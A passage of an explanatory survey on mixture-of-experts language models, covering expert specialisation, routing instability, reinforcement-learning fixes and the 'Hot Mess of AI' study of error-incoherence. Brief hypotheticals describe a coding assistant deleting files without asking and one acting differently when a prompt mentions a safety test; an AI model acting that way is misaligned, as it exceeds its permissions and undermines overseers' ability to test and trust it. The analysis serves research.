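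In the same study, they also trained simple classifiers in 12 models to detect 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a feature of computer code, from the activity of a few neurons. A single neuron often sufficed in a mixture-of-experts model, but less often in a comparable model without experts. Each classifier for an expert received only the tokens that the router had sent to that expert, so the tokens were already partly sorted.

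### Several unrelated specialities in one expert

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that an expert typically handles a collection of small, unrelated topics. Like Zhuo and colleagues, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to express a layer's vector as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Many of these features correspond to something a person can describe, such as the condition that ends a binary search in a computer program.

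For each expert, Lasy and colleagues found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it. They sorted the descriptions of all the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert handled one coherent topic, its 20 features would fall into a single cluster, and if they had nothing in common, they would fall into about 17. An expert's features fell into an average of 10.8 clusters in the OLMoE layer they tested and 11.3 in a layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

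Requiring a coherent topic to fit in one cluster is very strict, because a broad subject such as computing could cover several of the 50. The result is still hard to reconcile with one theme per expert, and it leaves much of the routing unexplained. On gpt-oss-20b, predictions based on these descriptions scored 0.49 out of 1, compared with 0.30 for predictions based on descriptions drawn from token statistics.

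Zhuo and colleagues asked how much each expert contributes to a feature, rather than what leads the router to select that expert. Because a layer adds up its experts' outputs, they could divide a feature's value exactly among the experts, apart from a constant. In the earlier worked example, expert 1 contributed 0.731 × (−2) = −1.46 to the second entry of the layer's output, and expert 3 contributed 0.269 × 6 = 1.61. A feature that measured only the second entry would have a value of 0.15. They count only positive contributions, so they would credit this feature entirely to expert 3.

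They applied the method to about a million features in each of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. In layer 30, the largest routing weight for a token averaged 23% of the total, but the expert that contributed most to a feature supplied 51%. More than half of the features in each layer had exactly one dominant expert, defined as an expert whose average share of the feature is at least 20%.

These features revealed specialities that a broad label such as "code" would hide:

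| Expert in layer 30 | Theme | Share of the expert's features on the theme | Share among other experts' features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java programming | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Web pages and interfaces | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

Zhuo and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 label all 128 experts in the layer and sort the labels into groups. The computing group had 28 experts and the mathematics and reasoning group had 20, while only one label mentioned art. Another 36 experts fell into groups based on the form of the text, language, or names and identifiers rather than on subject. The layer therefore contains both kinds of expert that the older camps described.

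Expert 72 is one of the mixtures that Lasy and colleagues predict. It dominates features about algorithms and features about exercise and health, which have no obvious connection. Experts 50 and 57 look more coherent, perhaps partly because Zhuo and colleagues measured how much experts contribute to the result. A Java expert may run on many tokens unrelated to Java but contribute little when it does. The difference may also come from the models, since Zhuo and colleagues studied only Qwen3, which Lasy and colleagues did not test.

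### Subject specialisation among neurons

Zhou and colleagues looked inside the experts. An expert in one of the six models they studied contains between 512 and 1,536 neurons. They scored each neuron's importance for a kind of text as

importance = ‖w‖ · √Σ (p · a)², summed over all tokens

Here, a is the neuron's activation on a token, p is the routing weight of its expert, and ‖w‖ is the length of the vector by which the neuron affects the layer's output. If p · a is 0.3 on one token and 0.4 on another, and ‖w‖ is 2, the importance is 2 × √(0.09 + 0.16) = 1. A neuron scores zero on any token the router does not send to its expert.

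Researchers collected text in five categories (general conversation, mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese) and split the documents in each into two samples. For each sample, they took the top 6.25% of the neurons in each layer, which for Qwen3-30B-A3B is 6,144 out of 98,304. Two samples from the same category shared 58–74% of these neurons, depending on the model, while samples from different categories shared 15–24%. Sets chosen at random would share about 6%. The categories also differ in source, format and language, which may explain some of the separation.

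Zhou and colleagues calculated how much the two samples would overlap if each kept the same number of neurons from each expert, but those neurons were chosen at random. The actual overlap was 22–40 percentage points higher, so the router's choice of experts does not fully explain the result. A subject depends on particular neurons within an expert, as well as on particular experts.

Subjects are also spread unevenly over the experts. For each subject, the 13–23% of experts with unusually many neurons important only to that subject held 66–83% of all such neurons. On new text from the subject, the routers gave these experts a share of the routing 4–26 percentage points higher than on other subjects. An expert can therefore specialise in one subject and still be used often for others.

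### How the findings fit together

Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what each study measured:

| Study | What it measured | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Routing weights, at the end of the prompt | Subjects share most of their top experts |
| Herbst and colleagues | The passages where an expert has most effect | Each expert has a narrow task |
| Lasy and colleagues | Features that predict selection | Each expert covers several unrelated topics |
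| Zhuo and colleagues | Contributions to features | Many experts have narrow themes, not all of them subjects |
| Zhou and colleagues | Contributions of single neurons | Subjects rely on different neurons, often in the same experts |

Suppose questions about medicine and questions about code go to the same eight experts. Their overlap on Wang and colleagues' measure is 1, the highest possible. Suppose also that each expert has 1,000 neurons, and that medicine and code each rely heavily on 60 of them, with ten in common. The neuron overlap is then 10/60, or 17%, which is within the range Zhou and colleagues found between subjects. The neurons would look specialised even though the experts containing them would not.

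An almost fixed committee of experts is harder to reconcile with the routing preferences that Zhou and colleagues found on whole documents. A likely explanation is that Wang and colleagues recorded routing only at the last token, but nobody in these studies has tested this by running the same procedure on every token of the same questions. That experiment would show whether subjects share experts throughout a question or mainly when the model is about to answer.

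### Why experts come to divide the work

Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might put unrelated topics in one expert. Topics that seldom appear together, such as algorithms and exercise, can use the same neurons without much interference. The penalty on unequal use may also work against subject experts. If a batch of training text is mostly legal documents, the penalty pushes the router to spread legal tokens over many experts.

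The mix of training data probably matters too. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that computing and mathematics have so many experts in Qwen3 because developers train on a lot of code and mathematics. They could not check this because Qwen3's developers have not published the mix.

In *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence by changing the training data. They compared routing on about 1,300 Hebrew passages and their English equivalents, to keep the subject the same. In the last layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano, Hebrew tokens went to a narrow set of experts, while English tokens were spread more evenly. Further training on text that was about 60% Hebrew and 40% English reduced this concentration and led more experts to serve both languages. A comparison using Japanese gave similar results.

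These explanations account for a division of work using only the training data, the loss and the router, without assuming that any expert has an interest in a particular subject or language.

### Silencing experts and removing neurons

An observed link between an expert and a type of text does not prove that the model needs the expert. Wang and colleagues tested this by suppressing the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time and rescaling the remaining routing weights:

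| Layer with its committee suppressed | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| 2 | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| 10 | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| 26 | 3% | 59% | 38% |

The damage is striking because the committees in these layers have only one to three members. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the test lacks an important control. They did not check whether suppressing the same number of other experts, or other experts with similar routing weights, would do as much harm.

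With the committee in layer 26 suppressed, the model gave an answer 62% of the time, and only about one in 20 of those answers was correct. A model that had merely lost its knowledge should do about as well as guessing among the four options, which would be right one time in four. The suppression may therefore have disrupted how the model gives its answer, or biased it toward certain options. The experiment shows that these experts matter for answering MMLU questions, but not that they control reasoning.

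Zhou and colleagues removed half the neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B instead of removing whole experts. When they kept the neurons that were important across eleven kinds of text, the model scored 0.6 out of 100 on HumanEval, a programming test. When they kept the same number but chose them using only the five kinds of text that involve generation, it scored 63.4.

Strengthening or silencing an expert could also change a model's style, the effort it puts into reasoning or how closely it follows a source. Bai, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied experts linked to how faithfully a model follows a given text, and Wang and colleagues cite this study as evidence that an expert's speciality depends on context. Such an effect would show that the behaviour depends on the expert, but not that the expert has an aim. If silencing the bracket-closing expert in OLMoE left formulas unfinished, the simplest explanation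 would be that the rest of the network relies on it to close brackets. The same reasoning applies to an expert whose removal makes answers shorter or less faithful.

### Whether any expert is a sub-policy

The bracket-closing expert comes closest to proposing actions, because it directly raises the scores of certain tokens. One can read its output as a preference for those tokens. Like any late expert, though, it only adjusts scores that depend mostly on the rest of the network. An early expert, such as the one for chemical word endings, has no clear preference among finished outputs.

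None of these studies reports an expert with a goal of its own. They measured subjects, languages, features and effects on test scores, and were not designed to look for goals. Having a speciality does not imply having a goal, since an expert that handles Java can contribute equally to a program that works and to an explanation of why a program fails. The mixed experts seem even less likely to have goals, because no obvious aim would unite algorithms with physical fitness.

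Evidence that an expert has a separate goal would have to show it pushing toward the same outcome in many contexts, including ones where this made the model's predictions worse. Finding experts that oppose one another would not be enough, because some opposition is normal in a sum, where one part can correct another that goes too far. In the layers Zhuo and colleagues studied, an average of 1.3 to 2.1 of the eight selected experts pushed against an active feature. They left negative contributions out of their analysis, so their results do not show whether particular experts regularly oppose each other.

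Experts also fail the remaining test within a layer, because they cannot respond to one another there. An expert in a later layer receives the combined results of earlier experts and its output changes with them, but this is true of every part of a layered network. No study here found an expert that changed its output to gain more weight from the router.

Even if no expert has a goal, the model as a whole might pursue different goals in different languages. Bar Joseph and colleagues found that scores on language benchmarks improved as the routing became more balanced. To find out whether the model's goals differ between languages, researchers would have to compare its choices, for example by giving it the same decision in Hebrew and in English.

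## How stable the choice of experts is

The router can send the same token in the same text to different experts on different runs, because the scores on either side of its cut-off may be almost equal. Studies of what experts do, however, usually treat the router's choice as a fixed response to the text.

### Near-tied scores

The four-expert layer worked through earlier sends the token (1, 2) to experts 1 and 3. Suppose that further training changes the router's list for expert 2 from (0.5, 0) to (0.5, 0.2499). Expert 2's score is then 0.9998, just below expert 3's score of 1. Suppose also that expert 2 returns (5, −3). If the first entry of the token's vector now falls from 1 to 0.999, experts 2 and 3 change places:

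| | Token (1, 2) | Token (0.999, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Score of expert 1 | 2.0000 | 2.0000 |
| Score of expert 2 | 0.9998 | **0.9993** |
| Score of expert 3 | **1.0000** | 0.9990 |
| Experts that run | 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| Layer output | (2.92, 0.15) | (4.27, −2.27) |

Changing one entry of the input by a thousandth moved the second entry of the output from slightly positive to strongly negative. A *dense* model runs all its parameters on every token, so it has no such cut-off, and a change this small would normally have a small effect on a layer's output.

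Swapping one expert for another does less damage in a model that runs many experts per token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs eight, a swap replaces the expert with the lowest weight, and the replacement may do similar work. When a model runs only one expert per token, the case discussed in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), a swap replaces the experts' entire contribution to that layer.

How often swaps happen depends on how many tokens are close to a tie. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) calls the share of inputs near a tie the "boundary mass". A router with little boundary mass would make steady choices even with a sharp cut-off.

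### Drift during training

Early in training, the router's scores change so much that a token can switch experts even when its top two scores are not close. In *StableMoE*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022) followed tokens through the training of BASE Layer, an earlier design that sends each token to one expert. They found that 40.9% of tokens changed experts at least once after the first fifth of training, 29.1% after the halfway point, and 15.4% after four fifths.

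Dai and colleagues regarded this as waste, because an input sent to three different experts over the course of training adjusts all three, but only one processes it in the finished model. They trained a small second router to copy the main router's choices from the token's identity alone, and froze it after a tenth of the training. In the smaller of their two language-modelling tests, the model with the frozen router had a perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of 18.93. Three other mixture-of-experts designs scored between 19.20 and 19.69. One of them assigns experts by a fixed formula, so its assignments never change, but it scored 19.25, no better than the best design with a learned router. Stability alone therefore does not seem to explain the gain.

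More recent models appear to settle sooner. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, saved copies of small models every 200 training steps and ran the same 16,384 tokens through each copy. The share of tokens that kept the same top-scoring expert from one copy to the next started at about 2%, near chance with 64 experts, reached 60% after a tenth of training and ended above 95%. *Grouter* (2026) also reports that routing is volatile early in training and steadier later.

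These results are closer to the older ones than they look. The copies are 5% of training apart, so the last fifth of training covers four intervals. If 5% of tokens switched in each interval, and different tokens switched each time, 20% would have switched over that period, compared with Dai and colleagues' figure of 15.4%.

Settling early can also do harm. Jha and colleagues argue that each expert then keeps receiving the same small portion of the text and overfits to it if developers repeat their data. In models with 128 experts, removing a single expert did 2.3 times as much damage after 32 passes over the data as after one. Swapping one expert for another probably matters more in models trained this way, since their experts are less interchangeable.

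### When two programs choose different experts

Developers often train a language model further with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a checker scores them, and an update makes the tokens in better answers more likely. One program generates the answers quickly, and another calculates the update. Both hold the same parameters, but they may add numbers in different orders, and because computers round, the results can differ. With three significant digits, adding 1,230 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,230, because the computer rounds 1,234 down each time. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

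Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often such differences change which experts are chosen. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in the generating program, then ran the same text through the training program. The choice of experts differed in about 10% of routing decisions, counting one decision per token in each layer. For 94% of tokens, it differed in at least one of the model's 48 layers, and on average it differed in about six layers per token.

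The differences cluster in some tokens. 6% of tokens kept the same route through all 48 layers, but only 0.6% would have if each layer had an independent 10% chance of a different choice. Some tokens may have near-ties between experts in many layers, or an early swap may alter the vectors that later routers receive.

The update can be distorted if a token takes a different route in training than it did in generation. Suppose the generating program gave a token a probability of 0.5, but the training program gives it 0.2 because a different expert ran. The token then appears in the answers 2.5 times as often as the training program's probability implies, so it has too much influence on the update. The update also adjusts an expert that wasn't used to write the answer.

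Ma and colleagues estimated the divergence between the two programs' token probabilities at 0.0015 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 0.0006 for the dense model Qwen3-8B. Tokens whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the mixture-of-experts model. The models also differ in size, so this comparison cannot show that routing is responsible.

Their remedy, *rollout routing replay*, provides a better test. The generating program records which experts it used, and the training program has to use the same ones. The training program still calculates the experts' weights from its own scores, so the router continues to learn. Replay reduced the divergence from 0.0015 to 0.00075. This comparison used the same model with and without replay, so it is good evidence that different routes caused about half of the original mismatch.

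The effect on training was large. Ma and colleagues used GRPO, a common method that compares several answers to the same question and favours the better ones:

| Model and task | Step at which training collapsed without replay | Best score without replay | Best score with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, fine-tuned: mathematics, one update per batch | 60 | 62.23 | 71.83 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, fine-tuned: mathematics, eight updates per batch | 120 | 48.84 | 68.05 |
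| Qwen3-30B-A3B, base version: mathematics, one update per batch | 105 | 61.69 | 70.73 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B: software engineering | 90 | 31.80 | 38.60 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, fine-tuned: mathematics | 100 | 23.55 | 26.43 |

Five runs without replay collapsed, and none with it did. In the first row, the two programs came to disagree by more than a factor of two on over 10% of tokens, compared with less than 0.01% in runs with replay. Replay made training only 3.45% slower. In the main mathematics experiments, Ma and colleagues tested each single run every five steps and reported its best result, which inflates every method's score and makes small differences unreliable. The difference in collapses is much harder to attribute to luck.

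Dense models can fail in a similar way. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes reinforcement learning on a Qwen 2.5-VL model, which has no mixture-of-experts layers. The reward collapsed partway through training when the developers did not correct for the mismatch, but training went smoothly when they made the two programs' arithmetic identical. Routing therefore adds to a mismatch that dense models also have.

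### Scoring whole answers

Routes also change because each update alters the parameters. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba, 2025) reported that after each reinforcement-learning update, about 10% of the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B activated for the same answer were different. The model uses eight experts in each of 48 layers, or 384 per token, so about 38 experts change per token. Ma and colleagues' 10% has a different cause, and it is the share of decisions in which the set of experts differed in any way.

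These changes matter because developers often make several updates from one batch of answers. By the second update, the model is no longer the one that wrote them. GRPO corrects for this one token at a time, using a ratio:

token ratio = probability under the current model / probability under the model that wrote the answer

GRPO divides each token's probability under the new version of the model by its probability under the old version, and limits the influence of ratios outside a set range, which was 0.8 to 1.27 in Zheng and colleagues' tests. If a swapped expert cuts a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.05, the ratio is 0.1, even if the rest of the answer is as likely as before. Zheng and colleagues found that GRPO needed an earlier form of replay, which reused the experts that the old version had activated, to train the model properly.

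Their alternative, GSPO, gives the whole answer one ratio, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

answer ratio = (product of all n token ratios)^(1/n)

Suppose one token has a ratio of 0.1 and all the others have a ratio of 1. In an answer of 10,000 tokens, the answer ratio is 0.1^(1/10,000) = 0.9998, which is inside GSPO's much narrower range of 0.9997 to 1.0004. In an answer of 100 tokens it would be 0.977, well outside the range.

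*Rethinking GSPO* (2025) argues that this average stays stable even if 10% of tokens switch experts. This stability depends on the increases and decreases in probability roughly cancelling out. If a tenth of the tokens each lost half its probability, the answer ratio would be 0.5^0.1 ≈ 0.93, however long the answer was.

Zheng and colleagues say that GSPO "fundamentally resolves" the problem of changing experts, and they used it to train the Qwen3 models of the time. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) objects that GSPO leaves the routing drift in place and may discard useful tokens when it excludes a whole answer. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, GSPO excluded about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, yet it reached better results with the same amount of computing. The two papers disagree partly about what counts as a solution, since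 GSPO makes training tolerate changed routes but doesn't make them rarer.

The two remedies can also work together. In Ma and colleagues' tests, GSPO did not collapse without replay, and adding replay raised its best score from 66.76 to 69.00. Developers differ over whether they need replay. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* calls replay the most important change for stabilising reinforcement learning that is specific to mixture-of-experts models. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a training system, reports that several of its recipes for such models use replay but its reference run for GLM-5.2 does not.

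### How other people's requests can affect an answer

A server processes many requests together in a batch, and some mixture-of-experts systems limit how many tokens each expert can take from a batch. The choice of expert for a user's token can therefore depend on other requests. Suppose the limit is three and the token has its highest score for expert 5. If expert 5 has room, the token goes there. If three tokens from other requests have already filled the places, the system sends the user's token to another expert or lets it skip that step. The token's scores are the same in both cases, and rounding does not cause the difference. Software that lets every expert process all the tokens the router sends it does not create this dependence.

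Batches also affect answers through rounding, including in dense models. Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B-A22B, a mixture-of-experts model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at *temperature* zero. Temperature controls randomness, and at zero the model always takes the most likely token. The runs still produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

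The article traces the variation to batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. Three operations add up long lists of numbers: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, which carries information between tokens. To save time, the software changes the order of addition when the batch size changes. Dense models use all three operations too. When Thinking Machines fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a speed test on Qwen3-8B, fixing the order increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds, even with an improved version of the method.

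This experiment cannot show how much of the variation came from the router choosing different experts. Identical arithmetic gives identical router scores, so the fix would remove changes of expert when scores are nearly tied, along with every other effect of rounding. To separate these effects, one could leave the arithmetic unchanged and force every run to use the same recorded experts. Any remaining variation would come from sources that also affect dense models.

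The output of dense models can vary a great deal even though they have no router. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran the dense model Qwen3-8B at temperature zero on 256 school mathematics problems, using two programs for the attention step. The text of the answer differed between the two programs on 55% of the problems, compared with under 1% between repeated runs of the same program. The wording can change without changing the result. In a separate test, reusing stored calculations from earlier requests altered 47% of Qwen3-8B's answers but lowered average accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. About 1.5% of all answers went from right to wrong, and about as many went from wrong to right.

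### Comparisons with dense models

Verma also compared models directly by sending one fixed prompt in five different batch settings and counting the distinct answers. He repeated the whole test five times:

| Model | Design | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Dense | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Dense | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Mixture of experts | 3.8 on average |

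The mixture-of-experts models varied at least as much as the dense ones, but this is weak evidence about the effect of their design. The models also differ in size and, in one case, developer, and Verma did not record which experts ran. An earlier single test gave two different answers for Qwen3-8B and four for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but repeating it reproduced neither count.

In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover (2026) found little difference between mixture-of-experts and dense models when he raised the temperature. He gave three models 240 arithmetic problems, once at temperature 0 and four times at each of three higher settings. Between temperature 0 and temperature 1, accuracy went from 30.4% to 30.3% for Mixtral and from 11.7% to 12.1% for Qwen2.5-3B, a dense model. For OLMoE, it fell from 5.8% to 3.8%. Grover attributes this fall to OLMoE's lack of instruction tuning, which trains a model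 to follow requests. The other two models had been tuned this way, but with only one untuned model in the test, there could be other explanations.

Grover measured consistency by how much overall accuracy varied between runs. By this measure, a model that got 30% of the problems right on every run would be perfectly consistent, even if it solved different problems each time. The models also differed widely in ability, and he compressed the two mixture-of-experts models to lower precision but not the dense one.

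There is even less evidence on rewording. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) looks for experts involved in recalling facts by comparing a model's behaviour on different versions of the same question. The method identified far fewer experts when it compared 11 English phrasings of each question than when it compared translations. The paper takes this as a sign that the important experts are sensitive to surface wording. Having fewer versions to compare may also have made the experts harder to detect, and the test did not include a dense model.

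None of these studies compares how consistently a mixture-of-experts model and an equally able dense model answer repeated or reworded questions. No other study that does was found, though one may exist. Jha and colleagues trained dense and mixture-of-experts models on the same data with equal numbers of active parameters, which would be a good starting point, but they measured prediction and overfitting. Researchers could test consistency directly by choosing pairs of models with equal accuracy, running them at the same precision in the same software, and counting how often each model gives the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded.

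### Whether a changed route is a changed goal

Many changes in routing make little difference to what a model writes. In Ma and colleagues' measurements, nearly every token took a different route somewhere in the model, but the average divergence between the resulting probabilities was small. The Feynman answers first split, whatever the cause, between two descriptions of the same birthplace.

A swap of experts can still change a close decision. Suppose a coding assistant is almost equally likely to ask before deleting a file and to delete it at once. A slight change in the probabilities could determine which it does, and the rest of the task would follow from that choice. Rounding can also change close decisions in dense models. If the swaps are accidental and favour asking on some runs and deleting on others, they add to error-incoherence but do not give the assistant a second goal.

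Mismatched routes during reinforcement learning can have lasting effects because the distorted updates remain in the parameters. Ma and colleagues observed collapses in which the model lost ability, but they did not test whether its choices had begun to favour different goals.

Routes would matter for goals if different routes consistently went with different choices. Suppose the assistant always asks before deleting files when the prompt mentions a safety test, and never asks otherwise. The mention might cause this by sending later tokens to different experts, or by passing information to those tokens through attention while their experts stay the same. Replay could help distinguish the two: a researcher could record which experts process the rest of the prompt without the mention, then force the model to use them for the same words when the mention is present. If the assistant stopped asking,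 its behaviour would depend on the route, but if it still asked, the changed route would not be necessary for the behaviour. None of these studies has run such a test.

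## Repeated runs: measuring inconsistency and averaging it out

Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so a model's answers would vary even if its routers chose the same experts every time. Because of this randomness, some errors appear only on some runs, while others recur on every run. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured the two kinds separately to investigate whether capable AI systems will tend to fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by acting erratically.

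### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

A model's *bias* on a question is the gap between its average answer and the right one. Its *variance* is the average squared distance between its individual answers and that average. Together they make up the error, which is the average squared distance from the right answer:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Error-incoherence is 0 if the model makes the same mistake on every run, and 1 if the mistakes differ from run to run and cancel out on average. Hägele and colleagues calculate it for a set of questions by dividing the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

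Suppose a model repeatedly estimates the length of a 2-metre table, and its estimates average 2.2 metres. The bias is 0.2, so the squared bias is 0.04. If the variance is 0.12, the error is 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.16, and the error-incoherence is 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75.

Averaging several runs reduces the variance but leaves the bias as it was. With n runs, the variance of the average is

variance × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

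where ρ is the correlation between runs. If the runs are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance falls to 1/n of its original value. Runs may be correlated if, for example, every prompt contains the same sample questions and these push all the answers in one direction.

| Runs averaged | Correlation | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
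| 4 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.075 | 0.65 |
| 32 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.09 |
| 32 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.062 | 0.61 |

With a correlation of 0.5 between runs, going from 4 runs to 32 hardly helps, because averaging can't remove the half of the original variance that all the runs share.

A reliable model can have a high error-incoherence score. In the coding tests, Hägele and colleagues record whether a program passes each automatic check. If a model fails a check in a share q of its runs, the squared bias is q², the variance is q(1 − q) and the error is q. The error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which is 1 − q, the share of runs that pass. A model that fails once in a hundred runs scores 0.99 on that check, and a model that always fails scores 0.

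The level of the score also depends on the formula. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues treat each answer as a probability distribution over the options. Their main formula uses logarithms, and its "average answer" is an equally weighted logarithmic pool of the runs. The alternative Brier score uses squared distances and a linear pool. Suppose a model is fully confident on every run but picks the right option in half of them and the same wrong option in the other half. Its error-incoherence is 0.5 under the Brier score and about 0.95 under the logarithmic formula, which assigns a very large error to a confident wrong answer. Hägele and colleagues found similar trends with both formulas, so the trends are more informative than the levels.

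### Reasoning length

The main tests, run in the summer of 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks were GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; MMLU; SWE-bench Verified, in which a model repairs 500 faults in real software; and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training goals.

Hägele and colleagues usually collected at least 30 samples per question. On GPQA and MMLU, they ran each question three times with each of ten different sets of example questions in the prompt. To check whether 30 samples were enough, they drew 100 per question from o3-mini. The overall estimates stabilised after about 30 samples, but estimates for individual questions did not always. In the multiple-choice tests, they asked the three commercial models for a probability for each option, so that an uncertain model could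 spread probability across several options instead of having to pick one.

Hägele and colleagues then sorted the questions by the model's average reasoning length, divided them into equal groups and calculated error-incoherence for each. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length on GPQA, SWE-bench and the safety questions. They call this their most robust finding. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more accurate, but error-incoherence rose with reasoning length in almost the same way at every size.

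Hägele and colleagues also asked open-ended safety questions, which had no single right answer from which to measure bias, so they converted the answers into vectors and measured only how widely these were spread. The spread also tended to grow as the reasoning got longer. In a multiple-choice example about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every run, though the researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest.

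Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question at the median reasoning length. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. On SWE-bench, they found the same when they split the runs by number of actions.

The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. A short argument may be able to support only one or two of the options, while a long one could support any of them. Longer runs would then end in more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model was answering. This explanation doesn't cast doubt on the correlation, but it weakens the case that long reasoning makes a model erratic.

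The same paper has more direct evidence against that causal claim. The commercial models let a user set a reasoning budget. Larger budgets improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning caused inconsistency, larger budgets should have increased it. More likely, a run becomes long when the model's first approach fails, and the approaches it tries next lead to different answers. Hägele and colleagues did not test this mechanism, but they counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait", a rough sign of backtracking. The count had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA and a positive one on MMLU.

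### Model size and difficulty

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long their largest Qwen3 model (32 billion parameters) reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their error-incoherence was also lower on the easiest questions. On the hardest questions, it stayed about the same or rose, although this trend was noisy.

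A model's error-incoherence can rise even as the model improves, if its bias falls faster than its variance. Suppose a larger model has a squared bias of 0.05 instead of 0.20, and a variance of 0.05 instead of 0.10. Its error falls from 0.30 to 0.10, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.33 to 0.50. Hägele and colleagues found that bias fell with size at a similar rate in all groups of questions, while variance fell more slowly on the hard ones.

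The evidence from other model families is mixed. On the hardest of five groups of MMLU questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with model size in Gemma 3, but not in Llama 3. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM points out that it fell with size in Gemma 3 on the other four groups. He considers it misleading to emphasise that larger models are "more incoherent" in several settings. The revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues calls the relationship between size and error-incoherence inconsistent, which fits the data better. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

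The effect of model size was clearest in an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small language models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions. Each trained model took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Error-incoherence rose with the number of steps, and as model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that the models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

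RobertM replies that bias in this task reflects a lack of ability, not a different goal. A small model that stalls halfway down the slope is not aiming for the halfway point. His objection seems right, because bias shows only that an error is systematic, not that the model is aiming for it. The objection also applies to the question tests, where a model that always gives the same wrong answer in chemistry probably just has a false belief.

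*The Hot Mess of AI* also includes a small survey that comes closer to measuring goal coherence. Six raters ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by how well a single fixed utility function could explain their behaviour. Another five ranked the same 60 by intelligence. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. These rankings are opinions, and a rater may find a clever agent's behaviour inconsistent because its plans are harder to follow.

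### Averaging o4-mini's answers

Hägele and colleagues tested averaging by collecting 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini. To form an ensemble of size E, they averaged the probabilities in E of these answers. They compared ten ensembles of the same size at a time and used no answer twice, so each ensemble could contain at most 32 answers.

Under the Brier score, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E and the bias did not change, so error-incoherence fell as the ensembles grew. Under the logarithmic formula, the bias also fell slightly, which Hägele and colleagues attribute to a small adjustment they made to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Statistical theory predicts the main result for any model whose samples are independent.

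Averaging makes a wrong aim as steady as a right one. Suppose a coding assistant should ask before deleting files, but deletes them without asking on 60% of runs. If an operator follows the majority of nine independent runs, the assistant deletes without asking 73% of the time:

| | Deletes without asking | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 60% | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
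| Majority of nine runs | 73% | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The vote has made the assistant more consistent and more harmful. If the assistant had deleted without asking on 40% of single runs, the same vote would have reduced that to 27%. Averaging probabilities, as Hägele and colleagues did, leaves the bias unchanged, whereas a vote can increase it.

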